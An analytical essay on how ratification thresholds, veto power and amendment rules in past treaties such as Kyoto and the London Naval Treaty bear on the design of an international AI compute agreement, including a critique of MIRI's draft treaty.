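At first, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol. It could take effect without industrialised countries that produced up to 45% of the group's emissions, as long as the rest joined. The largest emitter, the United States, produced 36.1%, according to the official table from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention under which governments negotiated the protocol.

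President George W. Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The remaining countries had 63.9% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, 8.9 points more than the 55% needed for the treaty to take effect. Russia had 17.4%, so it had a veto, since the others could reach only 46.5% without it. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short of having one. Australia's refusal to ratify in 2002 cut the margin to 6.8 points, so Japan and Germany (7.4%) could each have blocked the treaty if they had not already ratified it.

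No country had a veto under this threshold while everyone was willing to ratify, but Russia gained one as soon as the largest country left. Using 1990 as the base year also helped Russia. Its economy had since collapsed, and by 1999 its emissions were 38% below their 1990 level, but its ratification was still weighted by its 1990 emissions.

### What Russia gained before ratifying

Russia had little to lose by joining. Its target was to keep emissions at or below the 1990 level, and Douma and Ratsiborinskaya report in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* a Russian forecast that emissions would still be about 25% below that level at the end of 2012. Russia could sell the unused allowances to other countries. The American withdrawal gave Russia more power over the treaty, but it also removed the largest likely buyer and so reduced what Russia could earn.

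Russia won its first concession on the Kyoto Protocol in November 2001, when negotiators in Marrakesh raised the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by managed forests from 17.6 to 33 million tons a year. It still delayed ratification. In September 2002 the prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, promised to ratify "in the very near future", but a year later President Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow without setting a date. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said the treaty would doom Russia to poverty and later compared it to Auschwitz.

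Russia was also negotiating to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the European Union (EU) to agree. In October 2003 the EU had set six conditions, all about opening up Russia's energy market, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. The EU's main complaint was that cheap gas gave Russian exporters of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage.

The EU and Russia reached a deal on 21 May 2004. The EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Russia also got until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory, according to European Sources Online. The same day, Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia's parliament approved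 the treaty that autumn, and it took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

It is uncertain how much of this was in exchange for Kyoto. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*, Putin denied that the two issues were linked but added that the EU's concessions "cannot but affect positively our position". Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think Russia's hostility to the treaty was very likely a way to win trade concessions. They cite a European commissioner, Günter Verheugen, who told German members of parliament in January that Moscow wanted a political package.

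The EU might have had to give way on gas prices anyway. A month before the deal, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2004) called Kyoto a valuable bargaining card for Russia, but suggested a natural compromise in which Russia would raise its domestic gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, to between 2.5 and 3 times their starting level. Russia agreed only to roughly double the industrial price by 2010. The difference roughly indicates how much its veto may have gained it on this point.

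The delay did limited damage because the treaty's emission limits did not start until 2008. A compute agreement could not spare seven years.

### The same arithmetic for compute

Suppose a compute agreement takes effect once states with a set share of the world's AI computing power ratify it. In this example, the United States has 75%, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 5%, which is close to the estimate from October 2025. Europe and the rest each count as a single state.

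| Threshold | Smallest groups that reach it | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | United States alone | United States |
| 80% | United States and any one of the others | United States |
| 90% | United States and China | United States, China |
| 95% | United States, China, and either Europe or the rest | United States, China |
| 96% | All four | All four |

With a threshold of 80%, the agreement could start without China, which would defeat its purpose. At 95%, only one of Europe and the rest would need to join, and competition between them could limit the concessions either could demand. At 96%, both would need to join, so each would have a veto and could demand larger concessions.

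Only a threshold above 85% and no higher than 90% requires both the United States and China but nobody else. That range is narrower than the probable error in the data. If the two countries turned out to have 88% between them, a threshold of 90% would force them to find a third member. They could avoid this by fixing the shares in advance, as the Kyoto negotiators did. A simpler solution is to name the United States and China as the countries that must ratify, which has the same effect without calculating shares.

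What the agreement counts matters just as much. If it counted production of the most advanced lithography machines, the Netherlands would have 100% and could block the agreement at any threshold. If it counted machines in use, the Netherlands would lose power to Taiwan, South Korea and other countries with advanced factories. Each government would have reason to push for the measure on which it scores highest.

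A percentage threshold would be more useful for a later stage. The agreement could start with two countries and then tighten its limits automatically once members held, say, 97% of the world's AI chips. A holdout could delay the stricter limits, but the earlier ones would stay in force.

### The London Naval Treaty and construction by outsiders

An agreement that starts without a holdout leaves its members exposed to whatever the holdout builds. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* recounts that the five largest naval powers met in London in 1930 to extend the limits they had agreed in Washington in 1922. Italy wanted the right to a navy as large as France's, and France refused. Both countries signed the treaty but did not accept Part III, which limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so those limits applied only to the United States, Britain and Japan.

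Article 21 of the treaty (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) dealt with the risk that France or Italy would build too many ships. If a member thought that new ships built by a country outside Part III had materially affected its security, it could build more itself. It had to tell the other members how much more it would build and why. They could then make a proportionate increase, and neither increase needed anyone's approval.

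Article XXI of the 1922 treaty let a member that felt less secure call a conference, but the members could change the limits only "by mutual agreement", so any of them could stop the others from responding to an outsider. Under the 1930 treaty, a member could respond on its own authority.

The limits in Part III lasted until the end of 1936. Britain invoked the clause that year to keep old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan, a member, brought the system down, not France or Italy. It refused to renew the limits unless it got a fleet as large as the American and British ones. The next treaty, signed in 1936, had only the United States, Britain and France as its original parties, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It allowed members to respond to construction by any power, whether or not it had signed.

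A similar clause could work for the number of chips. In the example of A, B and C, A and B have five million chips each. If C, which is outside the agreement, went from 100,000 chips to 600,000, A and B could each claim another 500,000, an increase of 10%. Their limits would rise to 5.5 million each, and neither would have to leave the agreement to keep up. C would also know that A and B could match whatever it added.

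The clause would work badly for a ceiling on training runs. A warship took years to build in a visible shipyard, but a country with enough chips could finish a forbidden run before the members could respond. And if members fear any system above a certain level, whoever builds it, each member that copied the outsider would add to the danger. MIRI's researchers therefore want members to stop the outsider instead.

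A clause that lets each member judge its own security is also easy to abuse. A government that wanted more chips could exaggerate what C was doing. The members could require proof from a joint technical body, but if that body decided by consensus, this would restore the veto the clause was meant to remove.

### Rules for an interim deal

An interim deal has to start quickly, so its members may not want to wait for every parliament to ratify it. They can agree to provisional application, which means carrying out all or part of a treaty before it formally enters into force. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in 1990, needed every party's ratification. In July 1992 Armenia and Belarus had still not ratified it and could have prolonged the delay, so the parties began applying it provisionally. It entered into force fully that November.

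Provisional application is less secure than ratification, because a state can usually end it by giving notice. Russia provisionally applied the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy trade and investment, from 1994 and gave notice in 2009 without ratifying it. Some countries' constitutions also restrict what a government can apply without parliament's approval. These weaknesses may be tolerable for a first step between the US and China, such as notifying each other of large training runs.

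An expiry date reassures members that they can get out of a bad deal, but if renewal must be unanimous, any member can veto it or demand concessions for agreeing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this by letting a majority of its members decide, after 25 years, how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. In a two-member deal, either member can block renewal whatever the rule says, but the two can at least keep outsiders from having a say.

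Review dates matter more for compute than they did for ships. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over a three-year gap between reviews. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier, so an unchanged ceiling would allow much more capable AI.

Rules for changing a treaty can also create vetoes. Kyoto's first emission limits ended in 2012, and its members adopted a second set for 2013 to 2020. The new limits needed acceptance by three-quarters of the members, or 144 countries, including many that had no emission limits. They formally took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds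 every member.

Neither the United States nor China would let a majority of smaller countries tighten limits on its data centres. A compute agreement could instead require both countries, plus a majority of the other members, to approve any change. No single smaller country would then have a veto, though a large enough group could still block a change.

### What MIRI's draft gives the other members

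The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives nearly all the power to the United States and China. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which sets policy and appoints the head of the agreement's technical body. Any new Council decision needs both countries' consent, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council can invite other members of the agreement to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

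Under this arrangement, other countries would have to accept a lot of American and Chinese control. If Mistral wanted to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in France, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. The Council could also amend the agreement by itself. It would send its proposals to all members with an explanation, but the changes would take effect once the United States and China agreed. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but it could not overrule the Council.

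The two powers would also get a protection that no other country has. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, needs the Council's consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, but France could not. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both powers run their own verification, with access to all of the technical body's information. That would help the two powers monitor each other, but France would not get the same information.

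None of the draft's fifteen articles is devoted to how countries join or when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration for governments to negotiate over, so negotiators could fill this gap. The natural rule would be for the agreement to take effect when the United States and China ratify it, with other countries able to join afterwards. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest a declaration that it considers itself bound, with inspections under a separate arrangement like the one for its nuclear plants, which would give Taiwan obligations without formal membership.

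The rules would penalize countries that stayed out. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might be dangerous without supervision. Members would also promise not to obstruct reasonable measures against AI development in non-member countries. If one member sabotaged or bombed a project in such a country, the others would agree not to retaliate or treat this as aggression, but the non-member would have made no such promise. The Council would review whether the attack was justified, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

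A country that wanted to leave would also have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Taiwan could hardly accept this, since it would lose TSMC's production lines and the leverage they provide. Grabisch and colleagues find that a penalty for leaving can make the stable group larger, because members have more reason to stay. But a government that foresees the penalty also has more reason never to join.

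The draft's staged plan is easier for outsiders to accept. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. In the second, they would open secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries could make voluntary disclosures in the same format. Binding limits would come only after the two powers had tested ways to verify them. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one item in the second stage, but most of the first stage has not happened.

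The timetable for registering chips also gives smaller countries some time. Officials would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters covered would have two years. Countries without large data centres could therefore join somewhat later without leaving much of a gap in monitoring.

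### Votes without vetoes

States with no vote have good reason to stall, because their bargaining power is greatest before they sign. Once they join, the United States and China can change their obligations without asking them. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have no vote at the start, even though the MIRI Technical Governance Team names them as key players alongside the United States and China.

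The draft may reward stalling. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands would give up much of its leverage by joining at once, so it would do better to wait for the offer of a seat. Joining later would also be cheaper, because the founding members would pay for most of the early monitoring. The two powers could reduce the incentive to wait by publishing the requirements for a seat in advance and offering seats only to countries that join by a fixed date. China did something similar with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Its March 2015 deadline for founding members brought in Britain, Germany and France despite American opposition.

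Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer members can respond faster. They are clearly right if the Council decides by consensus. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting any proposal, a Council of two would adopt 81% of proposals, but a Council of seven would adopt only 48%.

That drop results from the consensus rule rather than the number of seats. A Council of seven that needed the consent of the United States, China and any three of the other five members would adopt 80% of proposals, almost as many as the Council of two. This figure assumes that members vote independently. It would probably be lower for proposals such as a cap on chip production, which suppliers might oppose together. But no supplier could block a decision alone, and all of them would have a vote.

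The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for MIRI's approach, since it openly gave five countries a privileged position and still attracted about 190 members. But it also promised the other members peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament, and its amendments bind only the countries that ratify them. A compute agreement could offer the same protection by letting members reject a new obligation, or leave without losing their factories if the Council imposed one. Washington and Beijing could then not change the rules as quickly, which matters because the technology is changing so fast. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the head of the technical body change some limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days.

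Voting rules cannot make the Netherlands or Taiwan hand over production records. The agreement could limit the effect of a refusal by letting its parts take effect separately, as the London Naval Treaty did when France and Italy rejected one part and accepted others. Scher and colleagues also expect that governments would split their draft into several agreements. Inspections of American and Chinese data centres could begin when those two countries ratified, while counting new chips at the factory would wait for Taiwan and South Korea. The suppliers could then delay only the part that depended on them, but more chips would go uncounted each month they did.
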